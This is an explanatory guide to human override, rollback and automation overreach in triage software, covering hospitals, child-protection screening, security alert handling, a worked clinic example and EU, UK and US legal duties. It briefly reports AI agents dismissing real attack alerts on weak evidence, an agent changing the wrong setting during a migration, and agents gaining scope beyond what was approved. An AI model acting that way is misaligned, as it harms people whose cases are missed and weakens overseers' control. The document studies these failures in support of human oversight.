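# Human override and rollback for automated triage: error thresholds, override logs and detecting overreach

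## How automated triage works and where people can intervene

Automated triage uses software to sort, score or rank incoming cases, which decides their order, route or level of attention. The term comes from medicine, where nurses sort patients by urgency because more arrive than staff can treat at once. Hospitals, welfare agencies and computer security teams now leave part of this sorting to software, and all of them face missed cases, which needed priority but did not get it (false negatives, or under-triage in emergency medicine), and false alarms, which got priority without needing it (false positives, or over-triage). People stay in control if they can correct the software in a single case, withdraw it altogether, and limit it to the work they approved it for.

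### Three cases

Most American emergency departments sort patients on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I, the most critical, to level V. A nurse assigns the level when the patient arrives. At UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, a machine-learning tool named KATE now also suggests a level. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* describes how KATE combines the intake form with the patient's earlier records, so it can suggest a more urgent level for someone who arrives with a fever and does not mention having sickle cell disease. Nurses make the final decision, and managers assured their union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding the tool.

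Nurses also make many of these errors without software. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, looked back at 5,929 patients in 21 Californian departments who turned out to have bleeding around the brain, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. They estimated that nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. Under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain typically waited 118 minutes for an order for blood-pressure medicine, compared with 85 minutes for those triaged correctly. Under-triaged heart-attack patients lost almost no time, probably because every department had a rule for a rapid heart tracing that applied regardless of triage level.

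Child protection call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, must decide whether to investigate each report of suspected abuse or neglect ("screen in") or dismiss it ("screen out"). The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports more than 80 such decisions a day. Since 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses the county's administrative records to produce a score from 1 to 20.

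The software case comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Detection tools raise far more alerts than the team can study, nearly all of them harmless, and a first-line analyst closes each one or passes it on. The security firm Sophos has automated part of this job with a system called AACT, which learns from analysts' past decisions and closes an alert when it predicts with enough confidence that an analyst would have closed it. According to Sophos's own figures, reported in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), the system processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them, with a false negative rate of 1.36%.

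### From incoming case to action

Automated triage follows much the same steps in all three settings. The software assembles a record of the case, scores the record and compares the score with a cut-off. The result either places the case in a queue or routes it out of the queue. A person may or may not then act on the case.

In Allegheny County, the screener checks the caller's account against official data and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The model then estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number, and the form defaults to screening in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" notice, and the form defaults to screening out. Supervisors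 regularly change both defaults. The investigator who later takes up the case never sees the score.

Infermedica, a commercial triage tool described in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), can work from as little as a patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms. It computes a risk score from these and proposes a red, yellow or green category.

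People should question what the score measures more than they usually do. A model can only learn to predict something the records contain, which is often a stand-in for what people care about. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood of harm to a child within two years, but the model predicts court-ordered removal, which doesn't include harm that no court hears about. AACT has a similar problem. Sophos labels an alert benign when an analyst leaves it out of an investigation, so an attack that analysts overlooked can enter the training data as harmless, and a system that also overlooks it is scored as correct.

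Setting the cut-off means choosing between more missed cases and more false alarms. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) reports both error rates for a neural network that looks for collapsed lungs. When the cut-off is set so that the network wrongly flags 5% of films without a collapsed lung, it misses 18% of films with one. When the cut-off is set so that it misses only 5%, it wrongly flags 20%. Lowering both error rates at once requires a better score from the network, because moving the cut-off lowers one rate by raising the other.

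People can intervene at each of these steps, but rarely the same people. A screener or nurse can correct the record and dispute the outcome of one case. Managers choose what the score predicts and set the cut-off, and those choices apply to thousands of cases they will never look at.

### Four degrees of authority

What a person can achieve by intervening depends on how much the organisation lets the software do. A practical test of this is what happens to a case when all the staff are busy.

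| Degree of authority | What the software does | If staff do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the queue | Sets the sequence in which people read cases | The case waits, perhaps for good | Chest X-ray worklists |
| Recommends | Proposes a level or a route | The case has no decision yet | KATE |
| Acts unless stopped | Sets a default | The default stands | Allegheny's two protocols |
| Closes a case nobody reads | Ends the case | The case stays closed | AACT |

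One product can combine several degrees of automation. AACT, for example, closes some alerts unread and ranks the rest for analysts. The common phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" cover only part of the table, because neither fits an alert that the system closes and no one opens. *The Accelerated Swivel Chair* (Bhasker, 2026) uses "human on the loop" for a system that acts by itself while a person supervises and can override it. The Allegheny defaults fit that description.

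People can still influence decisions when a tool sets the default. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), between December 2016 and November 2018 staff agreed with the tool on 61% of the reports it marked for automatic screening in. They reviewed the other 39% and overrode the default.

Closing cases unread saves analysts' time but removes the chance for a person to intervene. Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails that users report as suspicious are false alarms, and that its triage agent resolves these without an analyst. This is safe only if few real threats are closed by mistake. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack. The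 agents had to search the logs and then dismiss or escalate each alert. Even with the best of five common ways of organising their reasoning, they dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. They often closed an alert because a search returned no records, although this showed only that one search had found nothing.

The same researchers then built a design in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict and a dismissal needs stronger evidence than an escalation. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five designs. Two kinds of web scanning account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so neither error rate can be assumed to apply to other attacks. The rates are also not directly comparable with Sophos's 1.36%, because the benchmark labels come from a record of the staged attack, while AACT learns from analysts'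 own decisions.

### When a ranking decides the outcome

Ordering the queue seems to be the mildest of the four degrees, provided staff reach the end, because every case stays in the queue and a person decides each one.

Baltruschat and colleagues simulated a hospital's X-ray reporting over 11,000 days. When radiologists read films in order of arrival, those showing a collapsed lung waited 80.1 minutes on average for a report, and 890 minutes at worst. When software moved suspected urgent films forward, the average fell to 35.6 minutes, but the worst wait rose to 1,178 minutes because the network missed some collapsed lungs and the software put those films at the back. The more sensitive cut-off raised the worst wait further, to 1,293 minutes. A rule that moved any film to the front once it had waited too long brought the worst wait down to 979 minutes and added about three minutes to the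 average.

In that simulation the radiologists cleared the whole list once a day, so they read every film. Many real queues are never cleared. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that security analysts who face too many alerts often investigate only a limited number of them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody makes any decision. The ranking determines what happens to those alerts, however the software is officially described.

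People also rank some urgent cases too low. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study of 848 stomach biopsies across NHS Wales, 6 of the 40 cancers were in the routine queue, where median waits reached 26 working days at the slowest site. In a simulated workflow, the software flagged all six for priority on the first day. It also raised 23 false cancer alerts.

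### Override, rollback and overreach

People can control a triage system at three levels: one case, the whole system, and the system's remit. An override is a person's decision on one case that differs from what the system recommended or did. An override that raises the case's priority is an upgrade, and one that lowers it is a downgrade. In a rollback, the organisation withdraws the system, or part of its authority, and returns to an earlier version or another way of working. The way of working that takes over is the fallback.

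The fault to look for in a system's remit is automation overreach, which means the system has, in practice, wider scope or more authority than anyone approved or than the evidence supports. This can happen without anyone intending it. Microsoft's email agent began as the Phishing Triage Agent. Microsoft now describes its successor as a tool for phishing, identity and cloud alerts, and the list of supported alerts should grow, according to the documentation for Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*. For now, the agent can learn from analysts' corrections only on email and collaboration alerts. The wider product is not overreach in itself, but it would be overreach if a company tested and approved the email version and then let the agent close cloud alerts without a new review.

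A triage system can also gain authority without any change to its software. If staff stop disagreeing with its recommendations, those recommendations become, in effect, decisions. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In an opinion piece, Bhasker describes reviewers who rubber-stamp outputs because they see only a summary of what the software processed. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a system after seeing it err, which can lead staff to discard a tool that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

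A single case can strongly affect how much clinicians trust a triage tool. TechTarget reports that a UMass nurse who had disagreed with KATE about a patient's severity began to trust the tool when the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. This was only one patient, and a mistake by KATE might have made the nurse distrust it instead.

### A clinic inbox

Personal experience is a poor guide here, as a hypothetical clinic shows. The clinic receives 10,000 patient messages a month, of which 400 are urgent. Its triage system flags 800 messages, including 360 of the urgent ones.

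| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 440 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,160 | 9,200 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

The system catches 360 of 400 urgent messages, which is 90% (its sensitivity). Of its 800 flags, 360 are right, which is 45% (its precision, or positive predictive value). Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions. The software wrongly flags only 440 of 9,600 non-urgent messages, or 4.6%, but there are 24 non-urgent messages for every urgent one, and a small share of a very large group outnumbers a large share of a small one. With *p* for the proportion of messages that are urgent (the base rate), *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the share of non-urgent messages that the system flags:

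precision = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*) = 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.044) = 0.45

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the proportion of messages that are urgent. With *s* and *f* unchanged, 83% of flags are right if 20% of the inbox is urgent, but only about 17% are right if 1% is. Ndichu and colleagues cite a security centre where roughly 0.01% of daily alerts belonged to real attacks. At that rate, the clinic's software would be right about once in 500 flags. Complaints about false alarms are therefore weak evidence of a system's quality until someone has counted the real cases.

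Miss rates also depend on the denominator. The clinic's 40 missed messages are 10% of the urgent messages and 0.4% of all messages. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* gives under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. One study's 11% is 14 out of all 126 assessments, urgent or not, so it can't be compared directly with the clinic's 10%, which is a share of urgent messages only.

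The clinic's software performs better than a screen tested on a comparable real inbox. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians label 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, and found that 8.2% described a hazard. A screen that caught 85.5% of the hazards had to flag 729 of every 1,000 messages and still missed 12 hazards. Fewer than one flag in ten was right, even though hazards were twice as common as in the clinic's inbox. The clinic's figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy, and they are not a forecast of how a product will perform.

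Suppose a nurse at the clinic reads only the flagged messages. In a month she finds 360 urgent ones and 440 false alarms. Every urgent message she opens has a flag, so it seems to her that the system catches them all. But it missed 40, which are among the 9,200 messages that nobody opened, about one in every 230. If the system got worse and missed 200 urgent messages, with the same number of false alarms, her workload would fall from 800 messages to 640.

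A reviewer who opens only flagged messages can downgrade them but can't upgrade the urgent ones that the system missed. Those misses come to light when a patient complains, writes again or goes to an emergency department, or when the clinic audits a random sample of cases, including unread ones, and checks them in full. Until then, the reviewer can see that more than half of the flags are wrong, but she has no evidence of the more dangerous errors among the unflagged messages.

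## Deciding what the system may do without a person

When an organisation decides what a triage system may do on its own, it also decides which cases nobody will read. It should make this decision separately for each type of case, because software that can safely handle appointment requests without review may be dangerous if it handles reports of chest pain the same way. The law prohibits some fully automated decisions, however well the software performs. For the rest, the organisation can usually determine how much authority to give the system by answering five questions.

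### Five questions for each type of case

The decision depends first on how much harm a missed case would cause, which depends on what else would catch it. Under-triage delayed the Californian heart-attack patients only a little, probably because a separate rule meant they got a heart tracing anyway. A clinic with a similar safeguard can let its software do more without a person.

The decision also depends on whether somebody can undo the action. Staff can move a wrongly booked appointment, but they can't give a patient back the days she waited after the software closed her message. At Intercom, which makes customer-service software, an AI reviewer approves 19.2% of all code changes with no human reviewer, according to the company's *AI is approving our pull requests*. The AI reviewer doesn't approve large changes, and any engineer can ask for a human review. The engineer who ships a change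 must watch it go live and be ready to reverse it.

An error can be reversed only after somebody notices it, so the third question is how soon that would happen. *Stop trying to review AI's code faster* (Rousseau, 2026) describes an AI agent that changed the wrong setting while moving Rousseau's company, Rootly, to a new system. A feature in a test environment stayed broken for hours before anyone noticed. A wrongly closed case can go unnoticed for much longer, because people stop looking at a case once it is closed. *Automating Observability*, by the business-services company ZenBusiness, describes the company's agent for tracking recurring software errors. When an error stops appearing, the agent marks the issue "possibly resolved" and leaves a person to close it.

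Staff may also have information that the software lacks. A call screener hears the caller's voice, and a nurse may remember that a particular patient always plays down his pain. Staff with such information should see the case before the decision is final. Their check is less valuable when it is only a second opinion on the evidence the software used.

Finally, the decision depends on how many cases staff can read with care. LegalZoom's *Earning the Right to Act* describes an agent that drafts a correction to a customer's record and posts it in a chat thread with two buttons, Approve and Reject. This gives the support engineer real control if there is time to check the record, but with hundreds of drafts a day, pressing Approve would become a habit. At three minutes each, the clinic's 10,000 monthly messages would take 500 hours to read. If its nurses have 250 hours, they can read only half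 the messages, even if a rule requires them to read every one.

If a miss would be serious, hard to undo and slow to be noticed, the software should only order the queue or make recommendations, and a person should decide every case. The software can set defaults or close cases when errors would be minor, reversible and quickly noticed. If the first four answers call for a person but the fifth is that nobody has the time, giving the software more authority doesn't solve the problem. The organisation has to hire people or free their time by automating safer types of case.

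### Confidence bands and calibration

Many systems also use confidence bands to determine what the software may do in each case. The software acts when its confidence is above an upper cut-off, recommends an action when its confidence is in the middle band, and refers the case to a person without a recommendation when its confidence is below a lower cut-off.

Where the upper cut-off belongs depends on costs. Let *c* be the probability that the software's action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *r* the cost of having a person check. If the person would catch the error, letting the software act alone is cheaper only when

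(1 − *c*) × *L* < *r*, which means *c* > 1 − *r*/*L*

If a human check costs $2, the software can act alone above 90% confidence when a mistake costs $20, but it needs more than 99.99% when a mistake costs $20,000. Appointment requests and chest pain therefore can't share a cut-off, and each type of case needs its own confidence bands.

The formula also assumes that the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence, *c*, matches how often it is right. A calibrated system is right in 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. Suppose software closes 5,000 cases without human review, each at a stated confidence of 99.9%. If it is calibrated, about five of those closures are wrong. If it is right only 99% of the time, about 50 are wrong.

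Calibration can hold on average and still fail for a particular group. Five errors in 5,000 closures match a stated confidence of 99.9%, but if all five are among 100 messages that patients wrote in a second language, the error rate for those messages is 5%. Calibration can also fail when the mix of cases changes, as during a flu outbreak.

Calibration can't correct a score that predicts a proxy instead of the outcome that matters, as AACT's does. Calibration alone also doesn't make a score useful. If 4% of the messages in the clinic's inbox are urgent, a model that gave every message a 4% chance of being urgent would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help separate urgent messages from the rest.

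### Advice where people are unsure

Confidence bands, which are based on how sure the software is, don't account for how sure the person is. Some researchers propose that a system should advise people mainly when they are uncertain and give no advice when they already know the answer.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect this is partly because developers design algorithms to make the best decision themselves, even though a person will make it.

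In a hiring game that tested this, 1,083 online participants each judged 25 invented applicants as good or bad. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. A perfectly rational judge who knew only the role, or only the personality type, would be right 76% of the time.

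| Advice participants received | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best prediction, but silent on two of five personality types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best prediction for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but silent on two of five personality types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

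The 76.2% and 81.6% groups received different advice about just one personality type. Most applicants of that type were good, but only because the engineers among them were, so the standard algorithm recommended hiring everyone of that type. The tuned algorithm recommended rejecting them all, which was right for most of the non-engineers and wrong for the engineers. Participants could correct that error because they knew every engineer was good. The tuned advice led to better decisions, although it would have done no better than the standard advice if people had always followed it. People also overrode it more often, so a high override rate is not in itself a fault.

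The experiment supports tuning the advice more clearly than it supports withholding it. The best-performing group received advice on every applicant, but its lead over the group that received tuned advice on only some applicants was not statistically significant. In theory, the partial advice should have performed much better, with a rational person making one mistake in 25 decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess attribute the difference between theory and result to erratic choices when no advice appeared and to the complexity of the rule. But they also cite Noti and Chen, who found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the rest and could improve their accuracy.

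Real triage staff would find the task harder than these participants did. McLaughlin and Spiess gave everyone an explanation of the algorithm and a chart of how role, personality and quality were related, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. A clinic has no such chart, so it would first have to find out where its nurses go wrong without help.

### Two teams that triage software incidents

In 2026, two companies published accounts of agents that investigate faults in the companies' own software, and each company involves people at a different point in the process.

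*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, an AI coding product from Amazon. In less than 14 minutes, the agent had posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call read them and decided what to do. The agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data, and that the team can put a check in front of the rest.

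That percentage describes how the agent spends its effort but is a poor measure of risk. Out of 1,000 calls, 31 do something other than read, and one of those could matter more than all the others. Reading has risks too, because a wrong diagnosis can mislead a tired engineer. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) draws on his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic and rates language models as superhuman at observing logs but still prone to confuse correlation with causation when they look for a fault's root cause. Read-only access to the servers also doesn't protect against errors in the agent's own notes. Kiro's agent stores engineers' corrections for later sessions, and the code that captured them once accepted whatever text was pending.

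LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software, lets its agents go further before a person steps in. Its *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that take an alert to a proposed code change "without routine human intervention". The first investigates the alert and writes a repair plan if it rates the incident as real and actionable with medium or high confidence. The second checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, then approves the plan, rewrites it or rejects it. People handle the rejected plans. The third agent writes the code and sends it to the engineer on call for review.

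The second agent checks for false alarms and bad repairs but does little about misses, because it examines only plans, and the first agent writes a plan only for an alert it considers real. If the first agent wrongly dismisses an alert, it still posts a summary in the team's chat, but the second agent has no plan to check. Similarly, the clinic's nurse can't catch an urgent message that the system failed to flag if she opens only flagged messages. The confidence labels are also hard to interpret until somebody counts how often the "medium" judgements are right.

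Both accounts are self-reported, and both companies sell related products. Kiro's agent runs on the same command-line tool the company ships to customers, and LaunchDarkly sells software for controlling AI agents. The accounts are useful examples of how to divide the work, but much weaker evidence that the agents are accurate.

### Shadow mode

An organisation can collect its own evidence by first running the system in shadow mode, where it scores live cases but staff work as before and do not see the scores. If the software will later close cases unread, this is the best time to measure misses, because people still read the cases it would have closed.

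Staff make mistakes too, so the software can't be judged only against their decisions. Someone should check the cases where the software and the staff disagreed, and a random sample of those where they agreed. Before the software gets any authority over a type of case, the results should show that its miss rate is below a limit set in advance, that its confidence is calibrated for that type, and that staff have time for the cases it would refer to them. The results should also show where staff make mistakes without the software's advice, which designers need to know to tune that advice.

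It takes a long trial to show that an error is rare. Suppose that in one month of shadow mode the clinic's software would have closed 3,990 messages about appointments and forms, and that two of them were urgent. Because the count is so small, the true average could plausibly be as high as 6.3 a month (the upper 95% confidence limit), or one in about 630. If the clinic will accept at most one in 1,000, a month is too short to show that the software meets that limit. Three months at the same rate would give six urgent messages in 11,970, with an upper limit of 11.8, which is just under one in 1,000.

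Shadow mode can't show how staff will react to advice, because they haven't seen any. McLaughlin and Spiess separate the value of recommendations from the effect of people's responses to them, and records of unaided decisions show only the first. A system that passes in shadow mode should therefore still receive authority in stages. Amazon Web Services describes a way to enforce such stages for agents. During probation, a policy outside the agent blocks every tool that writes, executes or deletes. Promotion removes the block, and demotion restores it. Because the policy is outside the agent, the block holds even if the agent misreads its instructions.

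### The clinic's authority table

The clinic can now set out its decisions in an authority table, which divides its 10,000 monthly messages into four types. The last column shows how many urgent messages of each type the software fails to flag. These add up to the 40 misses already counted.

| Message type | Messages a month | Software may | People must | Urgent | Unflagged urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
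| New or worsening symptoms | 2,000 | Order the queue | Read every message the same day | 320 | 24 |
| Medicines | 2,500 | Recommend a nurse or a pharmacist | Read and route every message | 60 | 10 |
| Questions about test results | 1,500 | Send to the routine list of the clinician who ordered the test, unless flagged | Read the list within two working days; a nurse reads flagged messages at once | 16 | 4 |
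| Appointments and forms | 4,000 | Book, send forms and close, unless flagged | Read flagged messages | 4 | 2 |

Symptom messages get the least automation because a miss could be fatal and might go unnoticed until the patient reaches hospital. Medicine messages are usually less dangerous, but nurses and pharmacists may know about a recent change of dose that the software can't see. Clinicians notice a misdirected question about test results when they read it, so the software can route these questions by default if a two-day delay is acceptable. Patients soon notice a wrong booking, and staff can easily change it.

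Nurses and pharmacists would read all 4,500 messages of the first two types, plus 60 flagged messages of the other two. At three minutes each, that would take 228 hours, which fits within 250 if the pharmacists' time counts towards the total. Reading only the 800 flagged messages would take 40 hours. With the extra 188 hours, staff would read 34 of the 40 unflagged urgent messages, and clinicians would find another four within two days.

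The remaining two are appointment messages that the software closes without anyone seeing them. One might read, "Please cancel Thursday, the chest pain is worse and I can't drive." The clinic could add a fixed rule that sends any message containing certain words to a nurse, whatever its score. It should still run the three months of shadow mode before letting the software close anything.

The entry for symptoms is valid only if nurses clear that queue every day, which takes them five hours at about 100 messages per working day. When they run out of time, the software's ranking determines which patients wait.

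## Legal duties on human review, records and shutdown

The clinic used its own judgement to draw up its authority table, but for some types of case the law already decides part of what the table must say. As of December 2026, the rules in force come mainly from European and British data protection law and from American rules for federal agencies and health insurers. The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on overriding, logging and stopping a triage system, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

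### Which triage systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use as sensitive, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside body's approval before sale.

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, or triage emergency patients. Point 5(a) covers systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, and point 4 covers software that filters job applications.

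The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help organisations apply these categories, and the Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples. Software that listens to queued emergency calls and alerts the call-taker to a life-threatening one is high-risk, even though the call-taker decides what to do. Software that flags benefit applications for a fraud check by a human case handler is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The Commission therefore treats ordering a queue as potentially harmful. But software that only transcribes emergency calls falls outside point 5(d), and software that only works out which office should assess a benefit application falls outside point 5(a).

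The emergency-department example on the same page covers only tools that prioritise patients without clinical assessment or diagnosis. A tool that assesses symptoms would more likely count as a medical device and become high-risk by the product route. The clinic's software probably belongs there too, since it assesses how urgent a patient's symptoms are but doesn't serve an emergency department. A security tool such as AACT is on neither list in its ordinary use.

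Annex III has an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, such as translating an application. It is of little use to most triage tools because they score people on their personal records, which is profiling. *High-risk AI systems*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

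Duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment that took effect a week before that date, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

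A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. A private hospital could apparently buy an emergency triage tool in 2029 and owe none of these duties, provided the maker first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Triage software is often retrained, and sellers and regulators will probably argue over when retraining counts as a significant design change.

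The amendment also lets the Commission relax some duties for regulated products where product law already gives equal protection. That power covers the articles on human oversight and providers' logs, so the final duties on medical triage devices may be lighter than those in the Act's current text.

### Overriding and stopping a high-risk system

Article 14 is the Act's rule on human oversight. It applies first to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

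- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Nothing in this list requires a person to look at every output. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A triage system that closes cases without anyone reading them could satisfy the wording if staff can reopen a case, although they can't reverse a closure they don't know about. A regulator could still object, because Article 14 also requires oversight to match the system's risks and level of autonomy.

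Using the stop button to halt the clinic's software would leave nurses with an unsorted inbox and time to read only half of it. Whether that is a safe state depends on the fallback, which the provider doesn't control.

### Logs, monitoring and suspension

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

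Six months is a short time to keep triage logs. If the software ranks a patient's cancer as routine and the patient complains a year later, the log that would explain the ranking may have been lawfully deleted. The Act requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, and other laws on medical records may require a longer one. The logs record what the system did, but for most uses Article 12 doesn't require them to show what the nurse decided or why, so an organisation that wants an override log has to design one.

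The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's other duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, and deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used.

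The duty to suspend is the closest the Act comes to requiring a rollback, but the Act sets no error rate at which suspension becomes mandatory. A clinic that never measures how often its system misses cases might never have "reason to consider" that anything is wrong, although it would then be breaching its duty to monitor.

Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data about the system's performance after sale, under a written plan. The amendment dropped a compulsory template for that plan and required the Commission to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 72 itself. Since Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, it has little practical effect until those rules apply.

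### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the delay to the AI Act doesn't affect it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. If the decision is based on health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

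Most triage systems leave a person somewhere in the process, so it matters a great deal what counts as a decision based "solely" on automated processing. The EU Court of Justice considered this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a lender then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. In this case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that applicants would lose their protection if only the lender's step counted, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency, which can, would have no duty to do so.

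The ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another. The reasoning seems to fit a score that an organisation produces for its own staff, but the Court didn't decide that. It also didn't set a percentage of cases in which staff must follow a score before they count as drawing strongly on it. In Allegheny County, where the GDPR doesn't apply, staff overrode 39% of the reports marked for automatic screening in, so it would be hard to call those scores decisions in themselves. A unit that changes one recommendation in a thousand would find it harder to show that its scores aren't decisions. Its software might be right that often, but the unit would need evidence of that other than its staff's agreement.

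For the clinic, Article 22 matters most when nobody reads the message. Automatically booking an appointment is unlikely to affect anyone significantly, but automatically closing a message that mentions chest pain could. In guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection authorities give decisions affecting access to health services as an example of a significant effect. Under the same guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by adding a person who routinely applies the result without any influence over it.

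### Britain's looser rule and its limits

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in many more circumstances, provided they tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and offer human intervention. An employer could reject job applicants this way, subject to equality law.

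The old restrictions still largely apply to health data and other sensitive categories. A British clinic that let software turn patients away would still need explicit consent or a specific legal basis, so the reform changes less for medical triage than for hiring.

The 2025 Act also defines a decision based solely on automated processing, which the earlier law left vague, as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether there was such involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they should weigh it alongside all the available information, including factors the software didn't consider. A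 nurse who sees only a colour code and a "confirm" button would not meet that description, even if she confirms every case herself.

### American rules for agencies and insurers

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that healthcare uses such as diagnosis and risk assessment are high-impact.

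Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet minimum practices for these systems. They must test a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. They must also provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable, and a way for affected people to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This shutdown rule is firmer than anything in the AI Act, but it binds only federal agencies, not private hospitals or counties such as Allegheny.

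Some states require human review of insurers' decisions to refuse payment for care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide medical necessity, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and can't rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which includes software even though the law doesn't name AI.

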